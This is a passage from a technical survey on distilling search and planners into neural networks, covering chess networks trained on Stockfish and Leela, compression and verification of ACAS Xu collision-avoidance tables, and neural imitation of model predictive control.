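The largest student has 270 million parameters. It takes a standard text description of the position plus one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, roughly 30 times, and plays the move with the highest expected winning chance. A policy network in the strict sense would need only one pass, but like such a network, this program doesn't examine the opponent's replies.

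As in Hex, the student was stronger when its labels also covered the rejected moves. With 40 million training examples each, a small student that learned the values of moves was about 250 Elo points stronger than one that learned only which move Stockfish preferred.

Against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs, it reached only 2299. It also scored 2299 in a tournament that included its teacher, Stockfish, which scored 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

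The two Lichess ratings may differ partly because they come from separate pools of players, and partly because people resign lost games, while programs play on. But strong players who reviewed the games found that most of the network's losses to programs each resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop, and the opponent trapped the bishop by advancing another pawn.

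The network also played worse in unfamiliar positions. A version with 9 million parameters was rated 2054 against programs in standard chess, but only 1539 in a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

### Stronger networks since 2024

Later networks play better without search and need much less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) introduced the Chessformer, whose internal layout follows the geometry of the board. It learned from games played by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns the way AlphaZero does. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design. The ratings below all use the scale on which the 270-million-parameter network has 2299.

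| Program | Computation per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network distilled from Stockfish (2024) | One pass per legal move | 2299 |
| Chessformer (2024) | One pass | 2347 |
| Chessformer (2026) | One pass | 2374 |
| Chessformer (2026) | One pass per legal move | 2466 |
| Stockfish 16, the 2024 teacher | 50 milliseconds of search per legal move | 2711 |
| Leela with an older network | Search with 400 visits | 2858 |

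Absolute ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), for example, rates the 270-million-parameter network at 2505 and its 136-million-parameter version higher, at 2584. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, don't call any of these networks "grandmaster" because nobody has tested them at slow, classical time controls.

Search remains useful as networks improve, since a better network also improves the search. The 2026 Chessformer added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's full engine. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network trained on limited hardware has a rating of 1,658 on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

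### A rule that depends on the past

A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, so a winning player has to avoid repetition and a losing player may want it. Whether a move completes a repetition depends on the earlier positions, which the 2024 network's input doesn't include.

The input does include a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Two players need at least four turns between them to leave a position and return to it, so a position can't occur a third time until that count reaches eight turns. A low count can therefore rule out a third occurrence. At higher counts, two games can reach the same position with the same count even though only one is about to end in a draw, and the network has to give the same answer in both. More training data or a larger network would not change this.

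Ruoss and colleagues restored the check with a separate, hand-written rule. Before the program chooses a move, the rule uses the game record to test whether each option would complete a threefold repetition. If a move would, the rule replaces the network's estimate for it with 50%, the value of a draw. The program then avoids the repetition when it is winning, but takes the draw when, for example, its chance of winning is only 10%.

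The patch looks only one move ahead. Suppose the opponent keeps giving check, and the king can only step back and forth between two squares. By the time the rule detects a third repetition, every legal move may lead to it. The opponent's move can also complete the repetition, and the rule doesn't test for that. Avoiding the draw would have required a different move several turns earlier, when the network's estimates showed no sign of the danger.

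A more thorough repair is to give the student the missing information. Both Chessformers receive the current position, the seven before it, and a mark on each position that repeats an earlier one. Monroe and colleagues found in initial experiments that the repetition marks and other extra inputs made no noticeable difference to performance. This is to be expected, since the repetition rule decides few games, but a developer who looked only at average strength might remove the marks as useless. Supplying the information also doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. KataGo's input marks the moves that its repetition rule forbids, and the gift attack still succeeded.

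### Won games that the network does not finish

The second failure comes from the labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate. Ruoss and colleagues converted all these reports to a winning chance of 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five received the same label. Very large advantages also become indistinguishable, because the highest of the 128 ranges begins at 99.2%. Under the paper's conversion formula, that corresponds to an advantage of about 13 pawns, more than a queen is worth.

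If several moves fall into the top range, tiny differences in the network's estimates decide between them. The network keeps no record of its plan, so on the next turn it may switch to another winning one. An engine that counts moves to mate doesn't need such a record, because if it always plays the shortest mate it has found, the count falls each turn until the game ends. The network has no such count, so it can play on in a won position without making progress until it draws by accident or makes a losing mistake.

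To prevent this, the researchers used the teacher, Stockfish, during play. If the network rates its five best moves above 99%, Stockfish checks those ratings, and if it confirms them, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. This condition is fairly narrow. If a position has only three winning moves, the fifth-best move falls below 99%, so Stockfish never takes over and the network may keep switching between the three. The Lichess ratings also seem to describe the network with both patches, since the researchers introduced the patches for play against people and programs.

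*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, November 2025) reports both problems again. Its program, SOLIS, places each position in an abstract space and favours moves that lead towards the region of won positions. It also searches up to five turns ahead. In one published game it reached a winning endgame and then allowed a draw by repetition. In another it had several winning continuations for many moves in a row and still drew.

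SOLIS's search didn't help with repetition because the positions it examined didn't include the game's history. It didn't help much with finishing games either, because a mate in one and a mate in twenty both count as a 100% chance of winning. Running a planner restores a check only if the planner receives the information the check depends on. Hamara and colleagues chose not to call on Stockfish, and they list inputs about the rules and a preference for shorter wins as future work.

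### Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network

The network's input contains the whole position, so missing information can't explain its tactical blunders. A network could in principle compute the opponent's replies within its layers, and there is evidence that some networks partly do this.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela with the engine's search switched off. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used puzzles in which a player's first move prepares a second one. In one example, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' turns. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers used three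 tests to look for information about the third move in the numbers for the square where it lands.

1. They replaced the internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much the network's preference for the correct first move fell. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers on the third move's square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no special role, even the most influential one in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.
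2. They found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
3. They trained a simple reader, called a probe, on the internal numbers. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

The evidence is strong for the puzzles tested, but the selection was narrow. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their results were also weaker for the opponent's reply, whose square mattered much less than the third move's. They suggest that the reply may have been obvious in these puzzles. The weaker evidence about replies matters for verification, because a refutation is a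 reply by the opponent.

In a follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looked varied greatly with the position. Researchers have also reported learned planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) cite two of these studies, by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues, and point out that this line of work has mostly examined learned algorithms when they succeed.

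### How far the look-ahead reaches

Miłosz and colleagues measured how well the 2026 Chessformer plays longer forced checkmates when it chooses each move in a single pass, mostly using puzzles from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). A puzzle counts as solved only if every move by the winning side keeps the forced mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
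|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer puzzles require more correct moves, which by itself lowers the share solved. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing each result by the one above it, assuming that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after a correct first move. Even with this correction, the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets longer.

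A search can also miss a distant mate, but it can take more time when the position requires it. The network does the same amount of computation for a mate in five as for a mate in one. Its output also has the same form whether or not its internal look-ahead reached the end of the sequence of moves, so a program using the network can't tell from the move alone when to switch to a fallback.

### When the network finds the answer and plays something else

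A planner's check can block a move, but the result of any look-ahead inside a network is only one of many influences on its output.

Sandmann and colleagues found that other influences often override the correct move. They used the network from the 2024 look-ahead study and recorded, for each layer, the move it would have played if its computation had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 45.6% of them, the correct line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

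The look-ahead still worked on the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers repeated the three earlier tests on them, they found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. The correct moves were mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced them with quiet ones. Its later layers increasingly favoured considerations such as king safety over attack. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this preference, it played the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

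Cautious moves are usually good in chess, so it makes sense for a network to learn a preference for them from many games. Here that preference overrode a correct calculation. The search that produces the training labels would have given almost all its visits to the solution, so the labels were not at fault. A learned tendency towards caution may look like a safety check in most positions, but it doesn't test the particular move.

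More training can recover some of these moves. Miłosz and colleagues had the Chessformer play against itself without search for 2,000 training steps, so it learned from positions that arose in its own games. On 100,000 puzzles, one version solved 1,405 that the original had missed, but missed 383 that the original had solved. It improved mostly on puzzles where the original had ranked the right move second or third. It solved none of the 390 positions in which the original gave the right move a probability below 5%.

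Gains in playing strength were small, at most about 17 Elo points. When the researchers instead trained the network directly on puzzle solutions, it solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating in whole games fell by 258 points.

A small check at run time is more effective. Leela's network also has a value output, which in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles gave a higher value to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. A program that compared the two positions before moving would therefore have rejected nearly all of those choices, using the same weights. Monroe and colleagues tested this approach with the 2026 Chessformer by choosing the move that led to the position with the best value. Accuracy on 10,000 puzzles rose from 93.5% to 97.2%, but this method used about 20 times the computation of a single pass.

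## Aircraft collision-avoidance tables compressed into neural networks

Engineers can reduce aircraft collision avoidance to a table, train a network on every entry, and then compare the network with the table at every entry. Chess has far too many positions for this. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which steers unmanned aircraft away from nearby traffic. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration began developing to replace the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft had to carry.

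In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced the ACAS Xu table with neural networks that need about a thousandth of the storage. In simulations, their final networks led to about as few near-collisions as the table did. Other researchers later found encounters in which networks of this kind steer an aircraft into a collision.

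### A planner that finishes before take-off

Each second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The state consists of seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in altitude.

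Engineers computed the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter. In its standard form, the score of advisory a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for alerting the pilot. A near-collision usually means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. P is the probability that state s′ follows one second later, and the sum runs over all such states. The maximum is the score of the best advisory in s′. Each score already accounts for possible later states, so in flight the system only has to compare five stored scores.

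The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to 120 million states, but the remaining 600 million scores still take up over 2 gigabytes. That is too much for certified aircraft computers, where less than 120 megabytes would be practical, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

The system also needs the scores for all five advisories, not just the best advisory. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages each advisory's scores over several possible states, weighted by likelihood, and picks the advisory with the best average. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each one. A compressed version therefore has to reproduce all five scores accurately and rank them correctly.

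### From one network to 45

Julian and colleagues first considered other methods, including decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. An earlier paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, reported that folding the table along its left-right symmetry could not shrink it enough without hurting performance.

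A neural network trained with ordinary squared error can choose the wrong advisory because the best two often have nearly equal scores, and a small error can reverse their order. In states where the table advised a turn, this network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. The researchers therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalizes the network more heavily for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other. This widens the gap between the best score and the rest. Agreement on turns rose to 90–94%.

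The network took up 2.4 megabytes and disagreed with the table in 2.02% of all states. Disagreement was several times more common where the table called for a turn, as expected when most states need no action. Even so, in 1.5 million simulated encounters the network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000, against 1.55 for the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the network's smoothness. The table uses the nearest stored state, so its advice jumps from one grid point to the next, while the network's output varies continuously between them.

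However, the network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. The system may have to evaluate hundreds of states within a second, since up to 30 intruders can be nearby. The researchers therefore divided the table by its nine values of τ and five previous advisories, and trained a small network of about 11,000 parameters on each of the 45 parts. Only one network runs for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

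They also revised the table because it too often interrupted an alert with "clear of conflict" before the danger had passed. They then compared the revised table with three versions of the 45 networks in 10 million simulated encounters.

| Version | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Probability of an alert | Probability of reversing a turn | Probability of an interrupted alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
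| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Early-ending penalty applied separately | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Training also allows for online costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first version had 25% more near-collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues traced much of the problem to two explicit rules.

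### A penalty that the networks learned badly

One rule discourages the system from ending an alert too early. If the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight ahead, the table subtracts a penalty from the score of "clear of conflict". This is a soft constraint, because the system can still choose "clear of conflict" if the alternatives score worse.

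The test needs only a little geometry. Let x and y be the intruder's position relative to the aircraft, and u and w its relative velocity in the same two directions. The time to the closest approach, t, and the distance at that moment, d, are

t = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²)

d = √((x + tu)² + (y + tw)²)

For example, if an intruder is straight ahead and flying at right angles to the aircraft, with both moving at 200 feet per second, their closest distance would be about 0.71 times their current distance. If they are currently 5,700 feet apart, they would pass 4,031 feet apart, and there is no penalty. If they are currently 5,600 feet apart, they would pass 3,960 feet apart, and the full penalty applies.

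Most other penalties in the table fade gradually because dynamic programming spreads them to the states that lead up to the danger. This penalty can't spread that way because once the system issues "clear of conflict", the previous advisory is no longer a turn, and the penalty disappears at the next step. It therefore produces a sharp-edged band of scores at −15 or below in regions where the score is otherwise close to zero.

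A network computes a continuous function, so it needs much of its capacity to approximate a sharp edge. The small networks reproduced the band poorly, especially far from the aircraft. Accuracy also fell elsewhere because the same weights produce every score.

Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data, trained the networks on the smoother scores, and used the formula to add the penalty back to the networks' output. The near-collision rate fell from 1.846 to 1.564 per 10,000. This is the same kind of repair as the hand-written repetition rule for the chess network, but here the network had all the information it needed and approximated a sharp rule badly. Applying the exact rule takes only a few arithmetic operations at run time.

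### Adjustments that stopped working

The other rule was already separate from the table. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores at run time with "online costs", which let designers tune the system without recomputing the table. One of them lowers the scores of "clear of conflict" and weak turns when the previous advisory was a strong turn, so that the system doesn't weaken or withdraw the advisory too soon.

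When Julian and colleagues applied the online costs to the table, the region of strong turns around the aircraft grew, but the same costs changed the networks' advisories much less. The asymmetric loss caused this difference, because it had helped the networks choose the right advisory by exaggerating that advisory's advantage over the others.

Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" a score of −1.0 and a strong left turn −1.2. An online cost of 0.5 lowers the first score to −1.5, so the advice changes to the turn. A network might have learned scores of −0.8 and −1.6 for the same state. It also prefers "clear of conflict" before the adjustment, but the online cost lowers that score only to −1.3, so its advice doesn't change. Testing the network's choices without the online cost would not reveal this error.

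The remedy was to add the online costs to the table's scores during training, find which advisory then scored best, and use a loss function that favoured it. The networks still learned the original scores, but with errors skewed towards that advisory. Turn reversals fell from 4.35% to 3.14%, still above the table's 2.70%.

This rule remained active at run time but lost much of its effect because distillation had distorted the scores it acted on. Networks trained with one set of costs also may not respond correctly to another. If a designer changed the costs later, the exaggerated leads could again be in the wrong places, and the networks might need retraining.

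The final version of the networks had 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. If all encounters count equally, the difference is about 21 near-collisions in 10 million encounters, too few to show that the networks are safer. But compression caused no measurable loss of average safety on these encounters.

### Collisions under ideal conditions

The average depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs in the simulation. A collision-avoidance system can cause some collisions even if it prevents many more, and random simulations may never produce the encounters in which it causes them.

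Early attempts at more rigorous checks of the networks covered single decisions. For example, a verification program might prove that a network always advises a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for such programs, and an annual competition still used them in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* by Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) reports thousands of unsafe advisories from networks trained on a made-up collision-avoidance table. Even a correct first turn doesn't guarantee a safe encounter, because the system issues a new advisory every second.

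In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters in a closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Sensor noise and slow pilots therefore can't explain a failure under these conditions.

Their method works backwards from the collision.

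1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small groups of similar states, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
2. For each group, compute which states could have led to it one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
3. Keep only the states in which the networks would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no such states remain, or until the aircraft are far enough apart to be at the start of an encounter.

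The method rounds each state before giving it to a network, which keeps the number of cases finite. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had used this kind of rounding to check single decisions. If every group runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding, and use a finer grid if no collision results.

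The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft flew at 114 feet per second and the intruder approached from behind at 1,100. If neither had turned, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, according to the closest-approach formula above. Instead, the networks advised a right turn when the intruder was more than 50,000 feet away, and kept the aircraft turning right until the two were about 250 feet apart.

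In another case, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers mean directly behind the aircraft, but they are far apart as network inputs. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

The second case would have been hard to find by random simulation. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. The intruder was flying at 928 feet per second or faster in every collision.

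The system is meant for aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe only from 1,000 to 1,200, and it failed between 950 and 1,000. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once per second.

Safety proofs are easier for simpler systems. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved networks inspired by ACAS X safe, provided the aircraft's movements stay within certain limits. When they relaxed those limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared, and they restored the guarantee by adding online costs or making the system readier to alert. Their horizontal system assumed fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second for the two aircraft. Bak and Tran could also prove the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe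 at those speeds.

### Was compression the cause?

Bak and Tran did not run the original table on the same encounters, so the collisions they found show that the networks are unsafe but not that the table would have done better. Outsiders would have struggled to make this comparison because, according to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, the speed grid used for the original networks is not public.

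The collisions Bak and Tran describe seem to have different causes. The jump at 180 degrees would be a flaw in the network, because a table can store the same scores at both ends of the angle range. In a third encounter, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within their operating range of 60,760 feet, but the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending that range, which is a design limit rather than an error in how the networks imitate the table.

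The tested system also differs from the best version of 2018. Its networks have 50 units per layer, whereas Julian and colleagues describe 45. Bak and Tran's model takes each advisory directly from the networks, without the separate early-ending penalty or online costs. Adding them might have prevented some of the collisions or caused others.

Tables in this family can give unsafe advice even before they are compressed. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied the version for crewed aircraft, which advises climbs and descents. They used a computer-checked proof to work out where each advisory is safe, then checked the table's advisories against the result at all 649 billion combinations of its grid values. In 2.3% of these combinations, the table's advisory could lead to a near-collision although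 a safer one was available.

One such advisory told a climbing pilot to level off. The aircraft would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude if it had kept climbing, but levelling off led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this to a poor estimate of the time until the two aircraft met, and the developers began to correct it.

The 2.3% figure overstates how often the finished system would fail, because Jeannin and colleagues left out online costs and assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, although ACAS X might correct it later. Even so, a network that reproduced the table perfectly would have inherited real mistakes.

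### Agreement where a turn is necessary

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, directly compared five of the 45 public networks, one for each previous advisory, with the official ACAS Xu tables. The networks' output matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was a turn.

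The networks almost certainly learned from a different table than the ones Boniol and colleagues compared them with, so these figures do not establish that the networks choose the wrong action in about a third of the states where an action is necessary. Boniol and colleagues used tables from the standard published in December 2020, whereas the networks come from an earlier prototype. The official tables have ten values of τ and about 90 million states for each previous advisory, or 449 million in all. The prototype's table had nine values of τ and 120 million states in all.

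The paper doesn't discuss this mismatch. Some of the disagreement may reflect the developers' changes to the table rather than errors in the networks, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two. The 90–94% agreement on turns that Julian and colleagues measured on their own table is better evidence about compression, although it describes the single large network and not the 45 small ones.

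The direction of the difference is still plausible. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, trained new networks on the ACAS Xu table and found that accuracy fell as the aircraft came closer together. About 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, but only about 15% are when they are less than 5,000 feet apart. At very short distances, the advisories' scores are also similar, so small errors change which advisory is chosen.

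Boniol and colleagues also tested ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed as safety checks for the networks. The official tables violated four of them. Some of these properties had passed verification on a few networks, so either the tables contain errors or the properties don't describe what the system should do.

### Safety nets

If a network copies most of a table correctly, engineers can keep the table for the remaining states. Damour and colleagues built such a hybrid and called the stored part a safety net. A small program checks whether the current state lies in a region where the network might be wrong. If so, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network. Control engineers use similar run-time fallbacks.

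To find the doubtful regions, Damour and colleagues divided the continuous state space into boxes with grid points of the table at their corners. For each box, verification programs worked out every advisory the network could give inside it. A box passed if the table's advisories for that box included all of them. Every box that failed went into the safety net.

Checking a whole box also covers the states between grid points. Suppose the table and the network both give a strong left turn at distances of 10,000 and 11,000 feet, but the network gives "clear of conflict" at 10,500. The box check would find this error, which a comparison at grid points would miss.

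The test is weaker where the table's advisory changes within a box. If one corner calls for a left turn and another for a right turn, the test accepts either one anywhere in the box. Damour and colleagues report that 87% of boxes had only one permitted advisory. The rest lie on the boundaries between advisories. Checking the boxes also takes a lot of computation. The study covered only aircraft at the same altitude and at one fixed speed each, which left 304,000 boxes, and the slower verification programs still needed two to three days per network design.

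In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test on two open-source systems modelled on ACAS X, a horizontal one for turns and a vertical one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The networks were right at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one.

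Their guarantee covers only grid points, so the system rounds every real state to the nearest grid point before passing it to the network. The network therefore receives only inputs the researchers have checked. In the example above, the system would treat 10,500 feet as one of the two neighbouring distances and advise a left turn. Rounding eliminates the smooth transitions that Julian and colleagues credited for their first network's low collision rate. If engineers removed the rounding to restore those transitions, the guarantee would not cover states between grid points.

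The two approaches guarantee different things. Damour and colleagues let the network handle continuous inputs and limit what it can do throughout each region. Christensen and colleagues turn the whole system back into a table and use the network to store most of the entries. In both cases the original table is the standard, so a safety net reproduces any mistakes in it.

It isn't clear that the second approach saves space. Christensen and colleagues report that their horizontal system takes 4.76 mebibytes and their vertical one 222.83, compared with at least 4 gibibytes for a full ACAS X table. But their test systems are much smaller than ACAS X, with about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points. Their networks also learn only the winning advisory, and a plain list with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in about 2 and 35 mebibytes. They estimate that a more compact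 format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 mebibytes, which is smaller than the one-byte list but larger than a list with half a byte per advisory.

### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues used binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. Such a diagram reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, like a decision tree, but stores identical parts only once.

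Suppose a rule calls for a turn if the intruder is close and is also either straight ahead or approaching fast. A diagram that tests distance first needs no further tests when the intruder is not close, while one that tests direction first must test distance on both branches. The order of the tests therefore determines much of the diagram's size. For one of the ACAS Xu tables, automatic reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

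To build the diagrams, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each variable in binary. They chose a code in which neighbouring values differ in only one digit so that the diagram could merge neighbouring states, which usually have the same advisory. The questions about τ ended up last in the order, which suggests that τ has relatively little influence on the advisory. Boniol and colleagues infer that splitting the networks by τ, as Julian and colleagues did, may not have been the best division.

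Each of the five official tables takes up 944 megabytes, while its diagram takes up between 1.8 and 2.8. The five diagrams together need about 12 megabytes, well below the 120 that would suit older aircraft computers. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the scores, but a table of advisories alone would still need about 94 megabytes per previous advisory. The networks are smaller than the diagrams, at about 0.5 megabytes per table, but they only approximate the tables. On a desktop computer, the diagram took an average of 0.45 microseconds per decision, and the networks took 1.58.

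The researchers compared the generated program with every entry in the tables and found no differences. The diagrams also make safety properties easier to check. A program combines the diagram of advisories with a diagram of the forbidden cases, and any state that satisfies both is a counterexample in the real table. The researchers found the four violated properties this way.

However, a diagram that contains only the final advisory can't handle several intruders at once, because ACAS Xu does that by comparing scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that including the necessary scores would take about 15 additional bits and make the diagrams much larger. Online costs also change the scores, so engineers would have to apply them before building the diagram and rebuild it whenever the costs changed.

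## Neural networks that imitate constrained optimal control

Engineers could compute the ACAS Xu table before take-off because seven quantities, in coarse steps, describe an encounter. Controllers for chemical plants, quadcopters and cars often track too many quantities, or need too much precision, for a table. The usual alternative is model predictive control (MPC), in which a planner solves a new problem from each state the system reaches. MPC handles constraints explicitly but can be too slow, and researchers have trained neural networks to imitate it since at least the 1990s.

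### Planning under constraints at every step

At each step, an MPC controller measures the state and looks for the best sequence of N inputs, u(0) to u(N−1). It solves this problem:

minimize Σ cost(x(k), u(k)) + V(x(N)), with the sum running from k = 0 to N−1

subject to

- x(0) = the measured state
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))
- x(k) ∈ X and u(k) ∈ U
- x(N) ∈ E

The function f models how the system responds to an input. X is the set of permitted states, U is the set of permitted inputs, and V estimates the cost after the last planned step. The controller applies only u(0), then measures the new state and solves the problem again.

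The plan must end in the terminal set E, a region around the target in which a simple backup rule, the terminal controller, can keep the system within its constraints forever. Without this requirement, a plan could obey every constraint for N steps and still leave a vehicle one step from a wall, moving too fast to stop. If the controller has a valid plan now, it will also have one at the next step, because it can drop the input it has just used and add the terminal controller's input at the end.

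In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) applied MPC to a simulated chemical reactor. The state consists of a temperature and a concentration, and both must stay within 0.2 of their targets in scaled units. The input is a coolant flow between 0 and 2. The planner looked ahead 180 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Solving the problem took 0.71 seconds on average, about seven times the length of a step, so the planner was too slow to run in real time. A network trained on its solutions needed 3 milliseconds.

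### Why a close fit can still break a constraint

The simplest student trains on pairs of a state and the planner's first input, and minimizes the squared difference between its output and that input. As in the van example, clipping the output can keep it inside U but can't keep the next state inside X, and the loss penalizes dangerous and harmless errors of the same size equally. The direction of an error matters because optimal plans often run along a constraint. The shortest way around an obstacle touches it, so even a tiny error toward the obstacle can cause a collision.

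The squared error causes another problem when several plans are equally good. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, for example, passing it on the left may be as good as passing it on the right. The planner's choice then depends on details of the solver, and the training data contain both. A network that minimizes squared error learns the average of the two, which leads into the obstacle.

*Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best input is either x or −x. The imitating network learned to output 0, and more data did not help.

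They also simulated a robot that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circle. In 500 runs of 100 steps each, a network trained by plain imitation spent 861 steps inside the circle. A network of the same size spent only 108 steps there after training with a different loss:

loss = cost(x, π(x)) + V(f(x, π(x)))

Here π(x) is the network's output, and V is a second network that estimates the planner's total cost from the next state onwards. The planner in this experiment had soft constraints, so it could enter the circle, but with a very large penalty. V therefore contains information about the constraint, and either way around the obstacle gets a low loss. Soft constraints also let the planner produce plans for states inside the circle, where hard constraints would have left no valid plan to use as a label. Some of the 108 violations may have been unavoidable because a few runs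 started very close to the circle. The finished network still doesn't check its actions before taking them.

### A student that hits the obstacle its teacher avoids

Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, measured how much constraint satisfaction can be lost in distillation. In their task, a controller moves a point across a plane in 100 steps, and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 blocks the direct path to the target.

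The teacher was a small network trained by simulating whole runs and adjusting its weights to reduce a cost that included a penalty for entering the obstacle. It stayed out of the obstacle in all 500 test runs. The student was a twelve-term formula with coefficients fitted to the teacher's actions by least squares. It entered the obstacle in 60.8% of the runs and, in the worst case, came within 0.8 of the centre, almost halfway in from the edge. On average, the student's total control use was within 1% of the teacher's, so this measure did not reveal the collisions, although the student also finished further from its target.

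The student's action differed from the teacher's by at most 0.08 in the states the teacher visited, but by as much as 0.35 in the states the student reached by itself. Even the smaller error was too large, because an error of 0.08 moves the point by 0.08 in a single step and the teacher passed the obstacle with only about 0.02 to spare.

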